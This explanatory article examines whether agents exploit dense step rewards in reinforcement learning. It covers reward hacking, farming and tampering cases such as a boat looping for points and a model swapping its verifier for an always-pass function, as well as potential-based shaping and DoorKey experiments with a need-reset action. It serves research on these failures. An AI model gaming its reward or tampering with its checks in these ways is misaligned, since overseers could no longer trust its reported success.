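# Are dense process rewards in reinforcement learning generally exploitable by agents?

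## What is a dense process reward, and what counts as exploiting one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, another piece of software gives it a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it receives more reward. Engineers have long used this method for game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it on language models that solve mathematics problems, write code or operate other software. They can reward the agent once, for the final result, or along the way, for individual steps. Rewarding steps often speeds up learning, but agents have also collected these rewards without doing the task.

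### A key, a door and a goal

Researchers often use a small test task called DoorKey, in which an agent on a grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. At each step, the agent sees the squares near it and chooses an action, such as moving, turning, picking something up or dropping it. Its policy is the rule that turns what it sees into a choice of action, and training changes that rule. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the standard version gives no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door. An agent that reaches the goal at step t receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the step limit, so a faster solution receives a higher reward.

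The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with the factor γ (gamma) a little below 1. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used DoorKey with a 640-step limit and γ = 0.99. Across 200 sampled layouts, the median shortest solution took 17 steps. A solution of that length receives a reward of about 0.98, which discounting reduces to about 0.83. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, whether or not it does what the designer intended.

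### Paying for results and paying for steps

DoorKey's own reward is an outcome reward, given once for the final result. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and rarely reaches the goal, so it receives zero on most attempts and learns almost nothing from them. When it does receive a reward, that single number doesn't show which of its actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a solution 200 tokens (word fragments) long that ends in a wrong answer, and asks which step caused the failure.

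The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for getting the key and opening the door as well, and this can help a great deal. Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a harder relative of DoorKey in a follow-up study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. With the task reward alone, or with a small added bonus for new views, agents averaged about 5% success at best over two million steps of training. When Metoyer added a hand-designed reward for new views, picking up the key and opening the locked door, all 20 runs learned the task with the same amount of training.

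A dense reward is given often, while a process reward depends on how the agent does the work. People often use the two terms together, but they mean different things. Suppose a programming exercise gives a tenth of a point for each of ten automatic tests the finished program passes. Many people would call this reward dense, since most attempts earn something, and Bista notes that it is more informative than a right-or-wrong verdict. But it depends only on the finished program, so it is an outcome reward with partial credit. A single grade at the end for the quality of a whole chain of reasoning concerns process but is not dense. A dense process reward, or step reward for short, is given for single steps, turns or actions along the way.

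Designers get step rewards from hand-written rules, machine checks or trained scorers. With a rule, the programmer lists events and assigns a reward to each, as in the key-and-door example. A machine check can be a proof checker that accepts or rejects each line of a proof. A trained scorer, or process reward model (PRM), is a neural network. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common kind, which takes a problem and a partial solution and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how good the latest step looks. The designer must then choose an aggregation rule, which combines the scores into one training signal by taking their sum, average, minimum or last value.

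Training a PRM takes a lot of work because individual steps must be labelled. Human annotators labelled the steps for PRM800K, an early dataset, and later projects have used search procedures and formal verification software. Zheng and colleagues point out that solutions in two common test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so labelling them takes several times the work of marking final answers. Even when the labels come from exact software, the agent is trained on rewards from a PRM that imitates the software and may make errors.

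*A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that outcome rewards can also come from rules or from trained models. So if an experiment compares a trained step scorer with an exact check of the final answer, and the step scorer does worse, the cause could be when the rewards are given or that one reward is learned and the other is exact.

### How the reward changes the agent

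PPO and GRPO, two training algorithms used often in this field, both rely on the advantage, which measures how much better an action or attempt did than a baseline. Training makes actions more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which usually gets its baseline from a learned value function that predicts the return from each situation. PPO also keeps each update small. At a typical setting, once the probability of a favoured action has risen 20% above its old value, raising it further in that round does not increase the training objective.

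*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that needs less memory and does not use the learned baseline. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

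*VeriGate* (2026) observes that, with outcome rewards, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, GRPO reinforces the detour along with everything else. This is much of the reason people who train reasoning models want step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, however, that GRPO needs a different implementation for process supervision, so they cannot simply add step rewards to their existing setup.

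### What exploitation means

An agent exploits a reward when it increases the reward it receives without serving the intended goal. This is usually called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward over-optimisation among the near-synonyms.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea precisely by comparing a true reward, which represents what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the agent receives. The pair is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, although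 the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

That definition concerns what could happen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking for an agent that has already been trained. It occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. This test is more useful for judging experiments because it leaves out behaviour that is odd but harmless. In one of Metoyer's DoorKey settings, for example, the highest-reward route found on 199 of 200 layouts included dropping the key and picking it up again, which earned a little extra step reward, but the agent still went on to reach the goal.

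An agent is farming when it repeats a rewarded event in the task world to collect the reward again. Repeatedly dropping and re-grabbing the key is the textbook case, and Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups and ignored the track. An agent is tampering when it acts on the reward channel or on the information the channel reads. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates changes to the reward function from changes to its input. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, has a case of the first kind, in which a model replaces the function that verifies its answer with one that always passes. Metoyer's agents could change the input, using an action that reset the internal "needs" from which the software calculated their reward. Older writing often calls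 tampering wireheading.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into flawed reward signals and loopholes in the environment, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environment together define the task. Some exploits are neither farming nor tampering. For example, a language model can learn to write empty sentences that a PRM mistakenly scores highly, without repeating a rewarded event or interfering with the reward mechanism.

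### Three ways to fail

Suppose a trained agent collects step rewards and leaves the task undone. There is more than one possible reason, and the repairs differ.

The policy that maximizes a reward may not be the one the designer wanted. If a designer adds 0.1 to DoorKey's reward for every pickup, an agent can keep dropping the key and picking it up again. Each repetition takes two steps, so within 640 steps the agent can make about 300 pickups and collect about 30, while reaching the goal gives less than 1 and ends the attempt. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the pickups are worth more than 4. A perfect learner would therefore farm pickups, and a better training algorithm would only learn to do so sooner. The designer has to change the reward, for instance by using potential-based shaping, which adds step rewards without changing the best policy.

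A learner failure looks much the same from outside, but here the intended behaviour earns the most reward and the training algorithm does not learn it. In Metoyer's first study, the step reward for relieving needs could total at most 0.75 per attempt, and every sampled layout had at least one route to the goal that earned more than that in total. PPO agents with the reset action still failed to learn the task in nearly every run. This reward would have passed an audit that checked only the best policy. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that not all known examples of reward hacking were optimal under the proxy, and that reinforcement learning is well known to settle on suboptimal policies.

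Other signals just make learning worse. A PRM that marks sound steps as errors, or scores them almost at random, pushes the policy in useless directions and lowers its success rate. This isn't exploitation, because the agent has not gained reward at the goal's expense. Counting such cases as reward hacking would make step rewards look more exploitable than they are, though they are a fair reason not to use a particular PRM.

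Telling these apart requires a measure of success that is independent of the step reward. If the reward climbs while success stalls or falls, exploitation is the likely explanation. If neither improves, the more likely cause is the signal or the learner. Distinguishing a reward whose best policy is wrong from a failure of the learner also requires knowing how much reward the intended behaviour would have earned. Researchers can often compute this on a small grid. For a language model, they can at least score known good solutions with the same reward. If those solutions score higher than the exploit, the exploit was not the best policy.

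### What "generally" could mean

The question of whether agents generally exploit dense process rewards can mean several things, and the answer depends heavily on which is meant.

In the weakest sense, a reward is exploitable if some exploit exists in principle. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that it ranks all policies equally. Practically any imperfect reward is therefore exploitable in this sense, including outcome rewards. But the theorem shows only that there is some switch between two policies that raises one reward and lowers the other. It gives no reason to expect that training will make that switch, and useful unhackable pairs do exist for finite sets of policies.

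A second reading of the question is whether agents exploit most of the step rewards that people use. Published experiments are poor evidence on this, because researchers often build a reward in order to see it fail. Skalse and colleagues report that when Pan and colleagues constructed flawed rewards for nine settings, hacking occurred in five, but those nine were not a sample of rewards in use.

Another question is whether a result recurs when the task or the training algorithm changes. Metoyer's results across tasks are mixed. In the first study, the reset action did damage in both tasks, but farming appeared in DoorKey and did not persist in the other task. All of those agents were trained with PPO, so the experiments don't show whether the results would recur with other algorithms.

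Finally, "generally" may mean that exploitation grows with ability, so that stronger agents will exploit step rewards that today's agents do not. Everitt and colleagues expected tampering to become more common as agents improved, and Wang and colleagues argue that exploitation escalates with capability. According to Metoyer's summary, experiments by Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes with sudden jumps. This reading probably matters most for future systems, but it need not hold for every failure. If the policy that earns the most reward is wrong, a better optimiser should get closer to it and do more harm. But in a learner failure, the intended behaviour already earns the most reward, so a better optimiser should help.

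## When does a step reward make the wrong behaviour the best one?

This problem is much older than language models trained with step rewards. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned reward on the roughly half of each circle that took it towards the goal, and received no penalty on the other half. Riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is also very stable, so the agent could stay upright while it kept earning reward.

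OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People play it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

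OpenAI also reports that the agent earned more from the loop than it could have by completing the course normally. So the boat's reward was wrong, and a better learner would have had no reason to finish the race. Whether the bicycle's reward was also wrong depends on how much the agent would have earned by arriving.

### When looping beats arriving

Suppose an agent stands two steps from a goal. It earns 1 for every step that brings it closer, 0 for every step away, and a reward of G for reaching the goal, which ends the attempt. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

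An agent that steps closer, steps back and repeats this forever earns 1 on every other step. Its return is 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10.26. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 in step rewards and 0.95G for arriving. Looping is therefore the better policy whenever G is below about 8.74.

Looping for a while and then entering the goal earns a weighted average of the returns from going straight in and from looping forever, so it is never better than both. A perfect learner therefore either goes straight in or never arrives. A more patient agent needs a larger prize to make the goal worth reaching. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 50 and the prize must exceed about 48.7.

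A large enough prize fixes this example, but the designer has to know in advance how much reward the best loop can earn. That is easy to work out on a line with two squares. In CoastRunners, the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and they discovered the loop in the lagoon by watching the trained agent.

### Potential-based shaping

The natural repair is to charge the agent for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how large the charge has to be. The designer chooses a potential Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state of the task, usually a higher number for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

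F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. This is potential-based shaping.

In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The step from distance 2 to distance 1 now earns 0.95 × (−1) + 2 = 1.05, the step from distance 1 to the goal earns 1, and the step back from distance 1 to distance 2 earns −0.9. The straight walk gives a total of 1.05 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.0. Each circuit of the loop gives 1.05 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.195, so an endless series of circuits gives 0.195/(1 − 0.9025) = 2.0, the same as the straight walk.

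| Step reward | Return from going straight | Return from looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step nearer, 0 for each step away | 1.95 + 0.95G | 10.26 |
| Discounted change in potential | 2.0 + 0.95G | 2.0 |

With the new reward, any prize above zero makes going straight the better policy.

The match follows from how the shaping rewards add up. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sums them for an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The agent gains γⁱΦ(sᵢ) on entering a state in the middle of the attempt and loses the same amount on leaving it, so these terms cancel and leave γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the attempt goes on forever and the potential is bounded, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. The shaped return is then the ordinary return minus Φ(s₀), and the agent can't change where it started. In the example Φ(s₀) is −2, so both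 behaviours collect 2.0.

The same formula removes the incentive to keep picking up and dropping the key in DoorKey. Suppose the potential is 0.1 while the agent carries the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.099. Dropping it on the next step gives −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099, so the two rewards sum to zero. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted intrinsic motivation rewards, bonuses meant to encourage exploration, into potential-based form. They tested the conversion on DoorKey and another grid task, Cliff Walking. It stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training.

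Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is best with potential-based shaping is also best without it. The cancellation also means that shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies is unchanged.

They also proved a converse, that any step reward without the potential-based form makes a wrong policy the best one in some task, though not necessarily in the designer's own. The reward of 1 for each step nearer does not have this form, but it is harmless in the example as long as G is above 8.74. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the proof of the converse relies on an assumption about the task's dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who knows the task well can therefore use some step rewards that the potential-based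 formula excludes, but should otherwise stay with the formula.

### Where the guarantee stops

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the underlying reward, even when that reward is a bad one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. OpenAI's account differs slightly in that the game gave no direct reward for progress and the agent trained on the score. If OpenAI's account is right, making the target points potential-based would have removed the incentive to loop through the targets, but the designers would also have needed an outcome reward to make the agent finish.

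Krakovna and colleagues give another case, where the reward for the result itself was faulty. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. Adding any potential to that reward would have left flipping as attractive as before.

The cancellation leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which can change which behaviour is best in tasks that end, because the agent's choices determine the final state. Grześ gives an example with two possible final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second for any γ above about 0.1, even though its original reward is 0.

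Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state where an attempt ends, whether the agent reached a goal or ran out of time. The same state keeps its usual potential when an attempt only passes through it. In DoorKey, an agent that reaches the goal holding the key therefore loses 0.1 on the final step. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last move, but found that this does not work because the misleading difference in potential can occur one step earlier. A designer might be tempted to do something similar, because taking reward away at the moment of success looks wrong.

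The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns, or whether it learns at all. Although shaping adds the same total to every policy, it helps because the agent receives the signal earlier. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. One learner receives potential-based rewards. The other receives none, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two make identical updates. If they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all such learners do, they also choose each action with the same probability.

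On this account, a potential is an initial guess at how promising each state is, which experience gradually corrects. It therefore cannot change the objective, but a poor guess can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal for the first time. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic task, the time is only polynomial.

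Adding a wall to the earlier example shows the difficulty. The agent is one step from the goal in a straight line, but the wall blocks the way, and the only route round it first leads away from the goal. Under the distance potential, standing still earns 0.05 on every step, while the first step along the correct route earns −0.9. Over the long run, both choices earn 1.0 in step rewards, so the prize makes the detour the best policy. But for a learner that has never reached the prize, the short-term rewards favour staying where it is. Metoyer's agents likewise failed with step rewards too small to outweigh the goal reward.

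Wiewiora's proof covers Q-learning and extends to close relatives, but not to PPO and GRPO, which adjust the policy directly. The theorem about the best policy still holds for both because it concerns the reward, not the algorithm. However, they may respond differently to the same potential during training.

### How much room a proxy leaves

Potential-based shaping preserves the entire ranking of policies. A designer might hope that a roughly correct reward, which preserves less of that ranking, is enough. Skalse and colleagues investigated how much less is possible. They considered tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action, and policies choose actions based only on the current state.

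In this setting, a policy's return is a weighted sum of visit counts. The visit count for a state and action is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state, and its weight is the reward for doing so. Changing the reward function changes the weights but not a policy's visit counts. Unless two reward functions rank policies the same way, some change in the visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The agent can make that change if it can vary its policy slightly in every direction.

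Under the short version of the theorem, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant. The exact theorem makes an exception for two rewards that rank all policies identically, which covers potential-based shaping. This is the only exception when the agent can choose among all stochastic policies.

Skalse and colleagues showed that the result still holds when only policies with close to the maximum proxy return are considered, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each set still contains policies along with all small variations of them.

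A proxy reward that is unhackable when the cleaning robot acts deterministically can become hackable when the robot can act randomly. Suppose each of the three rooms adds 1 to the true return when cleaned, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, meaning that no change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return. If the robot can randomise, it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, for a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. Switching to a policy of always cleaning only the attic would then raise the proxy return to 1 and lower the true return to 1.

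A designer has more freedom when the set of policies is finite, such as all the deterministic ones. In the cleaning example, the designer can leave details out as long as all the omitted ones together matter no more than any single detail that remains. This condition is hard to meet with step rewards, because a designer who rewards three milestones and leaves out a dozen small requirements will often break it.

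Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order, however small the difference, even if the agent would never find the better policy. As an example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

### Another policy's progress as the potential

Potential-based shaping requires assigning every state a number that reflects progress. On a grid, the distance to the goal often works. But nobody has a ready measure of how far a half-finished mathematical argument is from the answer, and a poor substitute can slow learning.

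One way to get such a number is to use the expected return of some existing policy, usually written μ, from state s. This is the policy's value, V(s). If the designer uses V as the potential and ignores discounting, the shaped reward for an action is r + V(s′) − V(s). On average this is μ's advantage for that action, which is how much better it is to take the action and then follow μ than to follow μ from the start.

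Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage function of any policy μ, even a poor one, can serve as an optimal process reward. An agent that maximizes the sum of μ's advantages also maximizes the original reward, because the expected sum over the agent's attempts equals the agent's return minus μ's return, and the agent cannot change μ's return.

Jia and colleagues point out that some methods for training language models reward steps with the Q-value instead of the advantage. The Q-value is the expected return from taking an action and then following μ, without subtracting the value of the state. They constructed a task in which the policy that maximizes Q-value rewards earns a return at least 1/3 below the best achievable, on a scale where an attempt can earn at most 1.

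A smaller example shows why. An agent chooses between two roads, each two steps long. The safe road leads to a reward of 0.6 whatever the agent does. The other leads to a reward of 1 if the agent makes the right choice on its second step, and to nothing otherwise. μ always makes the wrong choice. With μ's Q-values as rewards, the agent earns 0.6 on each step of the safe road, or 1.2 in total. On the other road, it earns 0 on the first step, because μ would go on to fail, and 1 on the second step if it chooses correctly, for a total of 1. The agent therefore takes the safe road and gives up 0.4 of true reward.

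Adding up Q-values counts the safe road's prospects twice, while adding up advantages counts only the change at each step. If μ takes the safe road, that road earns advantages of 0 on both steps. The other road earns −0.6 and then +1, for a total of 0.4, which is the true difference between the two roads. Similar double counting can occur when a trainer adds up scores for the steps of a language model's reasoning.

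In practice the designer has to estimate the advantages. The usual method is to return to an intermediate state, take the action, let μ finish the task several times and check the results. This requires a checker for final results and the ability to restart from the middle of an attempt. Restarting is simple with partly written text, but a physical robot that has half-closed a drawer cannot return at will to exactly the same position.

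The estimates also have to be accurate wherever the agent might go. In Jia and colleagues' bound, the loss grows with the number of steps, the error in the estimates, and a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often some policy could visit a state-action pair than that pair appears in the data used to check the estimates. A trained scorer may be accurate on ordinary attempts but badly wrong about an action that μ rarely takes. An agent that maximizes the scores has an incentive to find that action, and the guarantee is then weak or empty.

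### Whether outcome data would have been enough

The possible risks of step rewards raise the question of whether they are needed. Jia and colleagues' main theorem gives a partial answer for offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of past attempts. Under standard assumptions about coverage, learning from data that show only the total reward is no harder statistically than learning from data that show the reward for each step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

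One simple method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up as closely as possible to the observed totals, then passes them to an ordinary offline algorithm. Researchers had expected this to need far more data, because a close fit to the totals on familiar attempts might not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

In a task with 20 steps and two possible actions at each, where the state is just the step number, random choices produce any particular sequence of actions about once in a million attempts, but each single action appears in half of them. Jia and colleagues showed that this coverage of single actions is enough. Errors in the fitted rewards could go unnoticed if they cancelled out, with one step too high and another too low. But many attempts pass through the same state with different beginnings and endings, and the errors cannot cancel in all of these combinations unless the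 fitted rewards for each beginning and each ending are nearly right, up to a harmless constant.

That argument depends on attempts sharing states. When a language model writes one token at a time and the state is the whole text so far, two attempts share no states after they diverge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case coverage of single actions essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts, so the theorem loses much of its advantage where designers most want to use it. Attempts can still share states if the designer describes the states more coarsely, but the description must then include everything that matters for later rewards.

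The theorem also assumes that the data already contain the relevant actions. The untrained agent in DoorKey lacks such data, and no analysis of its totals can provide information about a door it has not opened. Jia and colleagues leave online learning, in which the agent gathers its own data, to future work. Their result therefore weakens the claim that outcome labels contain too little information, but does not affect the case for step rewards as an aid to exploration.

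### Learning the reward from past successes

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, take a route that needs neither a hand-made potential nor restarts from the middle of an attempt. They sort past attempts into successes and failures and reward the agent for doing what it did in the successes. For a state s and action a at a given time step, the reward is

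r(s, a) = outcome reward + λ · clip(log(w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a)))

Here w⁺ is the share of successful attempts that contained this state and action at this time step, and w⁻ is the share of failed ones. The constant λ sets the weight of the step reward, and the clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β. An action earns a positive reward if it is common in successes and rare in failures, and a negative reward if the reverse is true.

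Tsao and colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the outcome reward. The proof assumes that the task has a fixed number of steps, actions have predictable effects, and w⁺ and w⁻ come from exact counts. If the agent makes a move after which it can no longer succeed in the time left, every remaining step earns the minimum, −λβ, because no successful attempt can have passed through such a position. A route that still leads to success earns at least this minimum on each step, plus the outcome reward of 1. For example, with ten steps left and a minimum of −0.1, a lost position is worth exactly −1 and a route to success is worth at least 0.

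By this argument, the best policy may still linger in places with high step rewards, but it leaves in time to finish. It is therefore guaranteed to succeed, though not necessarily quickly. The time limit plays the same role here as cancellation in potential-based shaping.

It also covers only the best policy. The step reward can still rank other policies differently from the outcome reward. An agent that always stays close to the paths of past successes but never completes the task may earn more step reward than one that usually strays from them but occasionally succeeds. Skalse and colleagues call such a pair of reward functions hackable. A learner that doesn't reach the best policy could settle on the one that never completes the task.

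The assumption that actions have predictable effects also matters. If chance plays a part, a reckless action that happened to work in a few recorded attempts can look as good as a reliable one. In real tasks, Tsao and colleagues cannot count visits, because the agent sees camera images and almost never meets the same state twice. They replace the counts with the output of a neural network trained to tell successful attempts from failed ones. They also use a single network for all time steps, although the theorem requires one per step. The proof therefore no longer strictly applies to what the robots learn from, so the experiments have to show whether the method works.

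On 16 simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO-90, a robotics benchmark, agents trained with the step reward averaged success rates above 80% in all three kitchens. On three tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, they reached about 90%, while the other reward methods brought no improvement. Tsao and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to pick up and place an object, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. The arm succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task. Training with the outcome reward alone did not improve it on the first two. These figures measure completed tasks, not step reward, so they are direct evidence that the agents were not collecting the reward in some other way. The samples are modest, with three training runs per simulated setting and 20 trials for each measurement on the real robot.

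A designer may not have successful attempts for the method to learn from. The pretrained policies that Tsao and colleagues improved in the LIBERO kitchens already succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time, depending on the task. When they trained agents from scratch on a third benchmark, they supplied 200 successful demonstrations, and the method did no better than an older one that imitates demonstrations. The designer also needs a reliable way to judge which attempts succeeded. On the real arm, a person did this. Without demonstrations or a capable starting policy, the method has nothing to compare. Every step earns the same minimum reward until the first success, so the agent gets no more information than it would from the outcome reward alone.

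## Can an agent go wrong when the intended behaviour earns the most?

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but a training algorithm may not find it. Metoyer examined such failures in two studies published in November 2026. In the first, nearly all the agents that could reset their own needs failed to learn the task, although solving it earned the most reward.

### A step reward with a ceiling

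Metoyer's agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a small amount g at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object, or changing the state of a door, empties the matching need. The sum of the squared needs is called the drive, and the agent earns reward by reducing it:

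D(h) = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

r = D(h before the step) − D(h after the step)

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Ignoring growth, the agent earns 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09 for the first new view and 0.25 for picking up the key. Dropping the key and picking it up again gains the agent nothing overall on that need, because it loses as much reward while the need grows in between as it earns from the second pickup.

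Both of Metoyer's tasks include an action called "done" that normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero. An agent that used it on the first step earned the whole 0.75 at once.

Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted step rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

The drive is never negative, so the terms after D₀ can only reduce the total. No policy can earn more than 0.75 in step rewards, however often it picks up the key or resets its needs.

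This is close to potential-based shaping with the negative of the drive as the potential. Exact shaping would give D(before) − γD(after) at each step and set the final potential to zero, so every attempt would earn exactly 0.75 in step rewards. Metoyer's reward leaves out γ, which slightly lowers the agent's return for every step that its needs stay high. The drive left at the end also lowers the return. Agents can therefore earn more by keeping their needs low, and the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

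Metoyer checked separately whether reaching the goal earns the most. An attempt that fails earns no task reward, so its total is at most 0.75. If any route to the goal earns more than that, the best policy must reach the goal. A median DoorKey solution earns about 0.83 from the goal alone, but growing needs can make the step rewards negative. Metoyer therefore replayed solutions on 200 layouts of each task. In the settings with a reset, the best solution earned at least 1.46 on every layout, using the reset once or twice before going to the goal. On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could compute the best policy, the reset added only 0.012 to 0.048 to the return.

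After the experiments, Metoyer made the comparison on the 200 layouts, assuming an agent that sees the whole grid. The trained agents saw only a 7×7 patch, and Metoyer did not work out the best policy for an agent with that view.

### What the reset action did

Metoyer trained agents on DoorKey and on KeyCorridor, in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. A run counted as solved if its success rate averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training. Some runs used advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each small batch of training data to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

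| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantage normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset action and 2 of 80 solved it with the action. With the task reward alone and normalisation on, 11 of 20 runs solved it. Adding the step reward at the slower growth rate raised this to 20, and adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1. So in that setting, agents did worse with a step reward they could trigger for themselves than with no step reward.

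The failing DoorKey agents picked up the key in 73–92% of attempts but opened the door in only 14–17%. Their attempts averaged more than 600 steps, close to the limit of 640.

### Tampering or failing to learn?

Policies that stayed close to random explain Metoyer's data better than agents discovering the reset and giving up on the task. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum with seven actions is 1.946. In the four DoorKey settings with a reset, median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94.

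A policy choosing uniformly among the seven actions would press the reset on 14% of steps. At the slower growth rate, the agents pressed it on only 6% or 10% of steps, depending on normalisation. At the faster rate, they pressed it on 27% or 19%. Metoyer had labelled each of the 80 runs a "tamperer" because it averaged at least one press per attempt, but a random policy would press about 91 times in a full-length attempt. Metoyer therefore offers the "safer summary" that PPO failed to learn the task while its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew, rather than that it learned to tamper.

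A rough calculation shows why agents needed almost no learning to collect the step reward. A random agent presses the reset about once every seven steps. At a growth rate of 1/160, each need reaches only about 0.04 between presses, so the drive stays below 0.01. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they earned 93–96% of the maximum possible step reward, but their total return was less than half that of the best routes that solved the task.

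Without the reset, an agent has to pick up the key and open the door to relieve its needs, and both actions bring it closer to the goal. With the reset, relieving its needs no longer depends on making that progress. After the first press, the agent has little left to gain from step rewards. To improve much further, it has to learn from the goal reward, which a nearly random agent rarely receives.

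The agents did occasionally receive the goal reward. Half of the 80 runs with a reset first reached the goal within about 27,000 of their two million training steps, and only one never reached it. But of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 had begun to learn the route and then lost it. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards from pressing drowned out the rare goal reward when PPO normalised the advantages. This explanation is untested. The runs without normalisation cannot settle it, because agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey without it either.

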